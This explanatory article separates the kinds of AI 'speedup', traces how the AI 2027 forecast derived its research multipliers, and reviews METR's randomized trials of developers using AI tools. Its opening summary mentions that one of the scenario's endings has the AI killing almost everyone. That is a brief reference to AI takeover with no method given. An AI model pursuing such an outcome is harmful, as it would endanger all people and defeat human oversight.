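# Measured AI coding speedups and the research multipliers assumed in AI 2027

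## What AI 2027 is, and the different quantities called a "speedup"

AI 2027 is a forecast, written as a story, of how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 to 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI becomes superintelligent (much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) by the end of 2027. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the AI kills almost everyone and one in which the company slows down and probably keeps its AI on humanity's side. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, when he left over concerns that the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Thomas Larsen worked on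 the scenario full time with Kokotajlo, Romeo Dean wrote the forecasts of computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, but that Kokotajlo's own median had moved later by the time of publication and that Lifland's was around 2031.

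The plot depends on a feedback loop. OpenBrain uses its models to help with AI research, the research produces a better model sooner, and the better model helps more. Suppose a step would take unaided researchers ten months. If AI doubles their pace, it takes five, and the model they have by then shortens the next step further. But each further improvement is also harder to find, and Lifland told AXRP that the team was very unsure how the two effects would balance. The scenario therefore depends a good deal on the modest multiplier it assumes at the start (1.5 in early 2026, with much larger ones in 2027), which is also the first part of the loop that anyone outside the story can check.

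Checking it is awkward because "speedup" and "uplift" can refer to at least five quantities, and one can be 4x while another is 1.1x. An example with invented, round figures helps distinguish them. A researcher at an AI company wants to know whether removing near-duplicate documents from the training text makes a model better. In a month without AI, the researcher works 160 hours. Half of that time goes to writing code for the filter, the scripts that launch test runs, and the plots. The other half goes to deciding what to test, reading results, and arguing with colleagues. The test runs use chips that several teams share.

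### Coding uplift, and how task time becomes speed

Coding uplift is how many times faster a person finishes a given piece of coding with AI. If the filter takes eight hours without AI and two with it, the coding uplift is 4x. The filter must be the same, and built to the same standard, both times.

Studies often report the change in time instead of the speed. To convert, divide the old time by the new, or equivalently:

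speed factor = 1 ÷ (1 + change in time)

A task that takes 50% less time is done at 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2x speed, and one that takes 25% longer is done at 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8x speed.

| Change in task time | New time as a share of the old | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| 80% less | 0.20 | 5x |
| 50% less | 0.50 | 2x |
| 20% less | 0.80 | 1.25x |
| 25% more | 1.25 | 0.8x |
| 100% more | 2.00 | 0.5x |

Ordinary English is treacherous here. "50% faster" means 1.5x, which is a third less time, while "50% less time" means 2x.

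In a randomized trial, the experimenters use chance to decide which people or tasks get AI, so that on average the groups differ only in that. A 95% confidence interval is a range around a study's estimate, calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Each end of the interval is converted to a speedup separately, so a range from 40% less time to 10% more becomes a range from 1.67x down to 0.91x.

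A coding uplift is also specific to the tasks it was measured on. People give AI the tasks it does well, so the time they save on those tasks is a poor guide to the time they would save on the rest of their work. For this reason, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the time saved on AI-assisted tasks in its analysis of coding-agent transcripts as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

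### Value uplift

Value uplift is how many times more valuable a worker's total output is with AI, whatever tasks the worker chooses. This choice of tasks distinguishes it from coding uplift.

With coding four times faster, the researcher's 80 hours of code take 20, and the whole of the old month's work fits into 100 hours, leaving 60 free. Suppose the researcher spends them building an interactive data dashboard that would have taken 240 hours by hand and that hardly anyone opens. All the coding that month went four times faster, but the month's work was worth barely more than before. METR (2026) uses much the same example to explain why its survey of technical workers asked about value as well as speed. A companion note on task substitution by METR (2026) calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks". AI saves a very large amount of time on them, but they have little value, and people do them only because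 AI has made them quick.

The note also shows how far a measurement of time can mislead. It compares two lists of tasks:

- The old tasks are what the worker would do in a world without AI. The researcher's old month takes 100 hours instead of 160, an uplift of 1.6x.
- The new tasks are what the worker actually does once AI is available. The researcher's new month, dashboard included, would have taken 400 hours by hand and took 160, an uplift of 2.5x.

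METR argues that value uplift should normally lie between the two. The old list understates it by ignoring what the worker gains from shifting towards work that AI has made faster, while the new list overstates it by counting the time a worker without AI would need for jobs that nobody would have attempted by hand. The gap grows as AI gets better at coding, so time saved becomes a less precise measure of value. In METR's example, an engineer splits the day evenly between documents, which AI does not speed up, and code changes, which it does. When AI doubles the speed of the code changes, the two figures are 1.33x and 1.5x. At five times the speed, they are 1.67x and 3x.

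All this assumes a worker who divides their time to produce the most value and knows how much AI helps with each task. The researcher with the unopened dashboard doesn't fit that assumption and ends the month with a value uplift near 1x, well under the supposed floor of 1.6x. People also build things because building them has become fun, or to learn a tool that will be useful later. METR lists learning among the reasons the ordering could fail in practice.

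### Researcher uplift

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output, as if the researcher did everything that much faster. "Everything" includes thinking, reading and meetings. Another name for it is serial labour acceleration. Had the researcher spent the spare 60 hours on more experiments of the same kind, with code and other work in the old proportions, the month would have yielded 1.6 months of research, a researcher uplift of 1.6x. (The hours that are not coding limit this figure however fast the coding becomes.)

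For someone who does only research, and whose colleagues value only research, value uplift and researcher uplift are nearly the same. They differ when other work also produces value. Suppose the researcher spends the 60 hours on a product demonstration that the company's leaders value as much as the month's research. The researcher's value uplift is 2x, but the researcher uplift is 1x, because the company knows no more about duplicate documents, or anything else, than it would have without AI. The two can also differ across a whole company. Kwa (2026), analyzing code output at the AI company Anthropic, notes that if the gains were mainly in non-research jobs, research would have sped up less than the company-wide figure suggests.

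Kwa also separates serial uplift from parallel uplift, in which AI is as useful as having some multiple of the current number of researchers. Three researchers at normal speed are generally worth less than one at triple speed, because they have to brief one another and the second experiment often depends on the result of the first. METR's survey asked how long it would have taken without AI to do work as valuable as last month's, and also how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need as a replacement. METR expected higher answers to the second question for this reason, so an answer of three copies should not be read as a researcher uplift of 3x.

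### The AI R&D progress multiplier

AI 2027 forecasts the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI helping than it would without. Algorithmic progress, or software progress, means getting more capable AI from the same amount of computing power. The duplicate filter is a small example, because the same chips train a better model if it works. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines the multiplier in weeks. If one week of research with AI achieves what N weeks would achieve without any AI from after 2024, the multiplier is N.

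Those weeks include the time that experiments take to run, so a large researcher uplift can produce a smaller multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical month at a leading company. Most of the computing power goes into one big training run. Teams share the remainder, each doing about one small training run a week, with quicker runs in between to test and debug. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiments, so there is little idle capacity for faster researchers to use. The researcher with the filter may have the next version ready on Tuesday instead of Friday, but the run still takes a week and the queue is no shorter. If everyone at the company works 1.6 times as fast on the same chips, each hour's worth of research gets only about 63% of the experiment compute (the computing power for testing ideas) it used to get. A researcher uplift of 1.6x might then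 mean a multiplier of 1.2x.

How much this bottleneck limits progress is disputed. Kokotajlo and Lifland reject the view that the parts of research that AI cannot speed up put a fixed ceiling on progress. Their counterexample is an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but has no skill at carrying them out. The company would learn more from every experiment, so progress could more than double even if no experiment finished sooner. The logic is sound, but it relies on AI that is good at choosing experiments, and a measurement of faster coding is not evidence of that skill.

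### Overall capability progress

Overall capability progress is the improvement in AI models from better algorithms and added training compute combined. Customers notice this combined improvement, and benchmark scores reflect it. The progress multiplier excludes added compute because Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two hypothetical projects, neither of which can significantly increase its compute.

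AI 2027 attributes about half of current AI progress to training compute. AI that writes code faster does not connect new data centres to the grid any sooner, so that half continues at its old pace. With equal halves, a research multiplier of 1.2x speeds up overall progress by only 1.1x, and a multiplier of 10x speeds it up by 5.5x. For large multipliers, the overall speedup is roughly half the multiplier, the rule of thumb Kokotajlo and Lifland use.

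Conversely, a company that triples its training compute may improve its models much faster than before even if AI contributes nothing to the research. Kwa also says that growth in compute speeds up progress but does not count as uplift from AI.

### Faster than what?

Each of these factors compares a pace with a baseline, which is either the pace in the same month without AI or the pace in an earlier year.

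The progress multiplier compares a month of AI-assisted research with the same month without AI. The month without AI is hypothetical, so Kokotajlo and Lifland specify what happens in it. Staff and computing power grow as they would have on past trends. Researchers may still use AI as material, for instance to generate training data or as the subject of an experiment, but not to think of experiments, rank them or carry them out. A multiplier of 100x means that a year of research makes as much progress as unaided humans would have made in a century. It doesn't measure whether research was faster than in the year before.

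A comparison with an earlier year uses two paces that really happened, but it also reflects everything else that changed in between. Suppose extra staff and chips alone would have made a company's 2026 progress 1.5 times as fast as in 2025, and AI then doubled it. The company reports three times the 2025 pace, but the multiplier is 2x. Suppose instead that the easy ideas had run out, so that without AI the pace would have dropped to three quarters of the 2025 level. With the same 2x multiplier, the company reports 1.5 times the 2025 pace. Researchers were also already using AI in 2025, so the baseline includes whatever help it gave them then.

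Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits curves to past scores to test whether AI progress has sped up compared with earlier years. Epoch AI, a research group, credits the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers could have developed these models with or without help from AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an inside study of a leading lab. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the study's headline figure as a multiple of Anthropic's "previous pace", and gives METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration comes from AI assistance as a separate, more tentative number. Converting the headline figure into a multiplier of the kind AI 2027 forecasts requires at least that second number.

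## The speedups AI 2027 assumed and how they were derived

In the story's early 2026, OpenBrain uses a model called Agent-1 for its own research. Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but is bad at long tasks, even simple ones, and Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management. With its help, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI, a multiplier of 1.5x. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, puts the story's multiplier at 1.9x by the end of 2026, after which it climbs steeply.

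| Date in the story | What OpenBrain has | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5x |
| End of 2026 | Improved versions of Agent-1 | 1.9x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as top human research engineers | 3x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4x |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, doing most of the research | 10x |
| August 2027 | A two-month lead over China, whose AI gives 10x | 25x |
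| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | 50x |

The multiplier rises slowly during 2026. An average of about 1.7x over the year would give OpenBrain about twenty months' worth of unaided algorithmic progress in twelve. Between December 2026 and September 2027, the multiplier doubles roughly every two months. Kokotajlo and colleagues were much less confident about this later period. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, the AI's own research starts to change those trends, and they thought it plausible that the year's events would happen up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario.

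The source of the speedup also changes in March 2027. OpenBrain then runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but AI 2027 still puts the multiplier at only 4x. Since AI now does all the coding, faster coding cannot explain much of the later climb to 50x. OpenBrain instead uses its coders to build training environments that teach Agent-3 "research taste", or judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. By June, most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully, although research would still slow by half without them. Real-world measurements of coding speed therefore bear directly on the multipliers up to March 2027, and only very indirectly on later ones.

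For the milestones beyond the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast multipliers of 25x for an AI that does the whole job of the best human researcher, 250x for one vastly better than that, and 2,000x for superintelligence.

### What the definition holds fixed

A multiplier of N means that one week with post-2024 AI equals N weeks without it, with neither side adding much computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest limiting increases in both total computing power and the size of the largest training run to about 1%, and they allow these increases only for trying out better algorithms.

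Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume that the number of human researchers follows its past trend, and they apply OpenBrain's figure to every company, which they call the least bad solution they found. Otherwise, if a company dismissed half its researchers because AI now did their work, the comparison would use only the remaining staff. The imagined week without AI would then go much worse than before, and the multiplier would jump although the AI had not changed. An employee answering a survey at a real company has the actual team in mind, so even a perfectly accurate answer could differ from the multiplier as Kokotajlo and Lifland define it.

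Progress can slow in absolute terms even while the multiplier is high. Suppose the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year. With a 1.5x multiplier, it would halve every eight months. With the 100x multiplier that Kokotajlo and colleagues use as an illustration, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if ordinary research would have hit physical limits after five to ten halvings, the AI would reach the same limits within about five weeks, and progress would stall.

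### From 100x coding to 5x research

The 5x for a superhuman coder is the only early value with a full derivation. Kokotajlo and Lifland define this milestone as the point when a company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The tasks include implementing experiments but not thinking of them or ranking them.

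That already makes coding 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise the figure to about 100x because there are also 30 times as many workers, and each matches the best coder instead of the average one. They chose 100 as a round number without calculating it, but the exact value matters little because coding takes almost no time by then.

With a 100x coding speedup, the researcher who spends 80 hours a month on code and 80 on everything else would finish the code in less than an hour and the month's work in about 81 hours. That is a researcher uplift of just under 2x. Someone reasoning from Amdahl's law, by which the part of a job that does not speed up limits the gain on the whole, would settle on that figure. Even 2x would be generous as a progress multiplier, because researchers also have to wait for chips.

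Kokotajlo and Lifland base the 5x figure on the argument that almost free code lets a company learn more from each hour of chip time. They list four ways this could happen and one drawback.

Flexible prioritization is the largest of these speedups, at 1.5x to 3x. Suppose a company gives its most valuable project 20% of its experiment compute. Giving that project all of the compute today would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle or do something unimportant while the team wrote the next piece of code. With a superhuman coder, the next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one ended, and the project could go about five times as fast. But the company would have to stop its other projects. If five projects were equally valuable, running one at five times the speed would gain nothing over running all five at normal speed. The gain in this example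 equals the value of the best project divided by the average value. The 1.5x to 3x estimate therefore amounts to a guess about how unequal research projects are, and it depends on managers being able to tell which one is best.

AI 2027 assumes a 1.2x to 2x speedup from smaller experiments, which means redesigning research to need less computing power. Some questions lose most of their interest at small scale, so the company can put more effort into the ones that don't, or into work that uses few chips, such as elaborate scaffolds (the software around a model that breaks a job into steps and gives the model tools).

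The estimate for less waste is also 1.2x to 2x. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that even medium-sized experiments at leading companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. Superhuman coders could check for bugs before each run, monitor it continuously, and stop it once the answer was clear or something had broken. They could also get more computation out of each chip.

Fancier experiments, with an assumed speedup of 1.1x to 1.5x, would test several variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations for a result. These experiments require more code than human engineers have time to write.

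The drawback is lack of diversity, at 0.8x to 1x. The coders are copies of one another and share the same blind spots, so a stuck coder can get a different perspective only from one of the remaining humans, while a human engineer could ask any colleague.

Because the factors multiply, the natural midpoint of each range is the geometric mean of its low and high ends. For flexible prioritization, that is √(1.5 × 3), or about 2.12.

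| Factor | Range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | 1.5x–3x | 2.12x |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2x–2x | 1.55x |
| Less waste | 1.2x–2x | 1.55x |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1x–1.5x | 1.28x |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8x–1x | 0.89x |
| All five multiplied | 1.9x–18x | about 5.8x |

Kokotajlo and Lifland ran the ranges through a simulation and also got 5.8x, with a 90% interval of 3.4x to 10x, much narrower than 1.9x to 18x. Their interval matches what one gets by treating each range as a 90% interval and the five errors as independent, so that overestimates of some factors tend to offset underestimates of others. Independence seems doubtful because flexible prioritization, smaller experiments and less waste all depend on how far plentiful code can make up for scarce chips. A forecaster who is too hopeful about one of them is probably too hopeful about all three. Kokotajlo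 and Lifland warn that their real uncertainty is larger than the interval.

They then rounded 5.8x down to 5x, which they called "just a guess", after listing reasons to go either way. The coders might also build better training environments or help somewhat with choosing experiments, which would raise the figure. But the hours people spend thinking and planning might become a bottleneck sooner than the list assumes, which would lower it. They noticed that the same method gives 417x for an AI that does a top researcher's entire job, which they found too high to believe. Two other methods, based on surveys of AI researchers, gave 26x and 24x.

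The 417x result is a reason to reduce the 5.8x by more than a small rounding down. Factor-by-factor estimates tend to come out high, and Kokotajlo and Lifland cite another example. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies were surveyed about an extreme case, in which 30 AI copies of every employee work at 30 times human speed. Their direct estimates of the overall speedup had a geometric average of about 5x, while their estimates for the separate factors, multiplied together, averaged 14x. Shrinking 5.8x in the same proportion would leave about 2x. Five respondents provide thin evidence, and the direct answers could be the mistaken ones, but Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred the survey-based methods over the list of factors when forecasting the later milestone.

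Another of Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates is hard to reconcile with a 5x speedup from a superhuman coder. They expect progress would be about 7 times as fast if every researcher did their whole job, including thinking and planning, 30 times as fast on the same chips. A superhuman coder speeds up only the coding, so 5x looks high by comparison. Part of the explanation could be that the superhuman coder milestone also brings 30 times as many workers, which the 7x estimate leaves out.

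The project's publications also give different multipliers for the superhuman coder. The story uses 4x for March 2027, but Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to the takeoff forecast for the reasoning, and that forecast uses 5x. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the companion supplement on when a superhuman coder would arrive, gives two more estimates. Jurkovic's median was 5.5x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 20x, and Lifland's was 8.5x, with an interval from 2.5x to 40x. Lifland also co-wrote the takeoff forecast, but its parameters were closer to Kokotajlo's views. The medians differ by much less than the width of either interval, so 2x to 20x is a reasonable range for testing the scenario, and the difference between 4x and 5x matters little.

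### The starting value in early 2025

There was almost no evidence of how much AI was speeding up research at the start of the scenario. METR had not yet run its randomized trial of early-2025 coding tools. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster than it would have been without them, and Lifland roughly agreed. Neither offers survey or timing data in support. The geometric midpoint of 3% and 30% is about 9.5%, close to the 1.1x multiplier they use as an example.

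Their next estimate is for AI that saturates RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks with numerical scores, rather than for a particular date. Humans given eight hours reached a median score of 0.66. Lifland and Jurkovic count a score of 1.5 as saturation, which they take to be about the level of the best humans, and the curve they fitted to past scores reached it in 2026. Jurkovic expected AI at that level to be roughly twice as useful as the tools of 2024, possibly more, and to make algorithmic progress 5% to 60% faster than in 2024. The reasoning behind this estimate already accounts for limited computing power. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that if AI raised researchers' productivity by 50%, compute bottlenecks might reduce the gain in algorithmic progress to 15%.

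This gives a way to check the 1.5x for early 2026, which Kokotajlo and colleagues don't break down as they do the 5x. In the story, Agent-1 scores 1.3 on RE-Bench, a little short of saturation. The geometric midpoint of Jurkovic's range for saturation is about 17% above the 2024 pace. Including the roughly 10% speedup from 2024 tools, the multiplier relative to no AI is about 1.3x. The story's 1.5x is within the range that Lifland and Jurkovic considered plausible but well above the middle, even though Agent-1 hasn't quite saturated RE-Bench.

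The baseline is also unclear. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition excludes post-2024 AI, which could leave the comparison team with 2024 chatbots, while the story's explanation of the 1.5x multiplier excludes all AI help. If the 2024 chatbots gave a 1.1x speedup, a multiplier of 1.5x over no AI would be only about 1.36x over 2024 tools. The difference would matter little for a multiplier like 5x, but here it removes more than a quarter of the claimed 50% gain.

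The AI Futures Project has since lowered its estimate for early 2025. In comments on a Second Thoughts blog article, Lifland called the group's uplift figures "more of an educated guess" because nobody can observe uplift directly.

### Filling in the values between

With a starting value and a value for the superhuman coder, Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation needed a rule for everything between them. The rule was exponential interpolation, in which equal steps of progress multiply the value by equal factors:

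v = v_now × (v_coder / v_now)^f

Here v_now is the current multiplier, v_coder is the multiplier at the superhuman coder milestone, and f is the share of the distance to that milestone already covered, from 0 to 1. The simulation measures distance in months of progress at the 2024 pace. If the superhuman coder is 40 such months away, f reaches 0.5 after 20 of them. Because progress keeps accelerating, the first 20 take more calendar time than the last 20.

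Lifland and Jurkovic's worked example starts at 1.1x and ends at Lifland's 8.5x. Halfway, the formula gives 1.1 × √(8.5 ÷ 1.1), or 3.06x.

In December 2025 they added a note that this formula was a bug. They had meant to interpolate only the gain over unaided research, which is the multiplier minus 1:

v = 1 + (v_now − 1) × ((v_coder − 1) / (v_now − 1))^f

In the same example, the gain starts at 0.1 and ends at 7.5. Halfway through, the gain is 0.1 × √75, or 0.87, which makes the multiplier 1.87x.

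| Share of the distance covered | Formula in the code | Intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10x | 1.10x |
| 0.25 | 1.83x | 1.29x |
| 0.5 | 3.06x | 1.87x |
| 0.75 | 5.10x | 3.55x |
| 1 | 8.50x | 8.50x |

The code's speedup was correct at the start and end but too high in between, so the simulated company sped up too early. Lifland and Jurkovic also attribute half of AI progress to computing power, so at the halfway point the code had overall AI progress at about 2.0 times its 2024 rate instead of 1.4 times. They estimate that the mistake shifted the model's median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the earlier models, puts full coding automation about three to five years later than they did, in significant part because the group had come to expect smaller speedups before that point.

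The choice of formula makes little difference when the multiplier is large. Halfway between 5x and 25x, the formula in the code gives 11.2x and the intended one gives 10.8x. The choice matters near 1x, where the 2025 and 2026 values are. The intended formula is also very sensitive to the starting guess there. With an endpoint of 8.5x, a starting gain of 3% gives 1.47x at the halfway point, while a starting gain of 30% gives 2.5x. Both starting gains are within the range Jurkovic guessed in April 2025.

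## Randomized trials of developers working with and without AI

By April 2025, when Lifland and Jurkovic had to guess how much AI was already helping researchers, several groups had run randomized trials of AI coding tools, and the main trials had shown gains. In the best known, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to build a basic web server. Programmers with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type, needed 56% less time, a speed factor of about 2.3x. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports the same result as a 55.8% "productivity increase", which could easily be misread as 1.56x. The largest set of trials, by Cui and colleagues, covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with the AI tool completed 26% more tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) attributes most of that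 gain to junior developers and reports that senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing measurable.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out two weaknesses in this earlier work. Some trials used artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server, which is unlike most software work and probably similar to many programs in the models' training data. Other trials used real work but counted units of output, such as pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). That count can rise without any gain in productivity if developers split the same work into smaller pieces. Most of the trials also tested models weaker than GPT-4.

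### METR's first trial

METR designed its own trial to avoid both weaknesses. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and broke up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. When AI was not allowed, they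 could not use any generative AI. The developers recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including time on fixes that reviewers asked for. Because each task was defined before the coin flip, developers could not look more productive by splitting it in two or writing longer code.

The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with this equation:

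log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

T is the time the task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. The forecast stands in for the difficulty of the task, so exp(β) is the ratio of time with AI to time without it for equally hard tasks. Before this adjustment, tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but by chance they were also somewhat harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106 for the other group. After the adjustment, AI made tasks take 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). As a speed factor, that is 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x).

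The interval barely excludes zero effect, and the trial had only 16 developers. The interval was somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues accounted for chance variation in which developers, as well as which tasks, were included. The trial is good evidence that these developers were not working much faster with AI, but weaker evidence that AI slowed them by as much as a fifth.

### The gap between perceived and measured speed

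The slowdown was unexpected. Becker and colleagues asked the developers to forecast AI's effect before the work and estimate it afterwards, and paid 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result.

| | Change in task time | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 1.64x |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32x |
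| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

The developers' estimates afterwards are more troubling than their earlier ones, because by then they had done the work. They thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and their estimate of their speed was about 1.5 times what was measured.

The developers were fairly good at estimating in general. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They could also tell which tasks suited AI. The slowdown shrank as the expected saving grew, and AI caused no slowdown on tasks where a developer expected to save at least a third of the time. But they misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, which is also what people have to estimate when a survey includes a question about how much faster AI makes them.

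Developers might have misjudged their speed partly because they mistook easier work for faster work. A few said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. But others noticed no difference in effort, so Becker and colleagues left this explanation open.

In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey of the company's staff, partly because METR's earlier research, including this trial, had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Still, the gap between 1.25x and 0.84x comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools. Dividing every self-reported speedup by 1.5 would assume that the error stays the same across jobs and as tools improve, and the trial provides no evidence of that.

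### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations using surveys, interviews and 143 hours of hand-labelled screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing conclusive on the other ten. They warn that the sample is too small to settle any one explanation.

Together, the five factors offer a fairly simple explanation of the slowdown. The developers overestimated AI, so they kept using it when it wasn't helping. They knew their own code very well, which left AI little to add, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they had more experience with. The projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Finally, much of what a contributor needs to know about an old project isn't written down. For example, a strange line of code may have to stay because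 an older version of another program depends on it.

The recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more. Three quarters of them said they read every line the AI wrote.

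The developers reported that AI saved time on some tasks and wasted it on others. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the work and did the task by hand. Another, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves changes to a project's history) for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. A third, who maintains a million-line imitation of a web browser, asked an agent to write large numbers of similar tests. The agent kept breaking the project's conventions even though the neighbouring folders were full of examples, and the job took more than four hours instead of the expected one. This developer found working with AI more fun, like a game of getting the agent to do everything, but doubted that it was faster.

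Becker and colleagues also looked for flaws in the trial that could have produced a false slowdown. Some developers switched to Cursor from another editor only for the AI tasks, but those who used similar editors throughout still slowed down by 24%. In three of the 54 recordings of tasks without AI, the developer used it anyway. Developers left some assigned tasks unfinished, which could bias the comparison if they had skipped hard tasks when they couldn't use AI. However, those who finished every task still slowed down by 21%. Timing the work from the recordings instead of the developers' reports made almost no difference.

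Developers were paid the same hourly rate with and without AI, so any incentive to work slowly would distort the comparison only if it slowed them more in one case than in the other. Becker and colleagues chose hourly pay over bonuses for finished tasks because bonuses would have encouraged developers to split tasks up or lower their standards.

### Practice with the tools, and unusual codebases

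A common objection to the result is that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Becker and colleagues reply that they trained everyone in a live session and that developers with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the rest. They also report that excluding each developer's first eight AI tasks made no meaningful difference.

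Only two developers in the trial are known to have had more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, too few to show whether long practice helps. The first was about 25% quicker with AI, which seemed to support the objection. AI slowed down the second, who reported only after the paper appeared online that they had over 100 hours of experience before the trial. With both in the group, the estimated effect was roughly zero. The evidence does suggest that a few dozen hours of experience made little difference with the tools of early 2025. It doesn't cover the later practice of running several agents at once, because developers in the trial worked mostly on one task at a time.

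Becker and colleagues largely accept the other main objection, that the codebases were unusual. The projects averaged about ten years old and had strict standards for new code, and the participants knew them about as well as anyone could. The researchers found evidence that the projects' size and age and the developers' familiarity with them all contributed to the slowdown, so they say their result is compatible with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They also thought better AI might soon speed up even these developers. METR (2025) described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting.

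### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones supplied over 800 tasks from 143 codebases, including smaller and newer projects than before. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out whole tasks as well as suggest code. The coin flip for each task worked as before, but METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

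| Group | Change in task time | 95% interval | Speed factor | Interval as speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero effect. The returning developers' apparent improvement, from a group average of 0.84x to 1.22x in under a year, is uncertain because the later figure comes from ten people, and the six who didn't return may have differed from them.

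The new developers' measured gain was smaller, which is surprising if old, complicated codebases were the main cause of the original slowdown. Their projects were more varied, so AI should have helped them more. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance. The new developers may also have kept more of their tasks suited to AI out of the trial.

METR considers the raw numbers an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping by early 2026, mainly because of selection effects, which arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, because being assigned to do it without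 AI would be too painful. METR was also paying a third as much as before, which probably made these selection effects worse.

The first trial also had some of this problem. One participant, who worked on the code of a discussion website, left out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones. But METR hadn't heard such concerns while recruiting, and developers in early 2025 had less reason to expect to lose much by working without AI.

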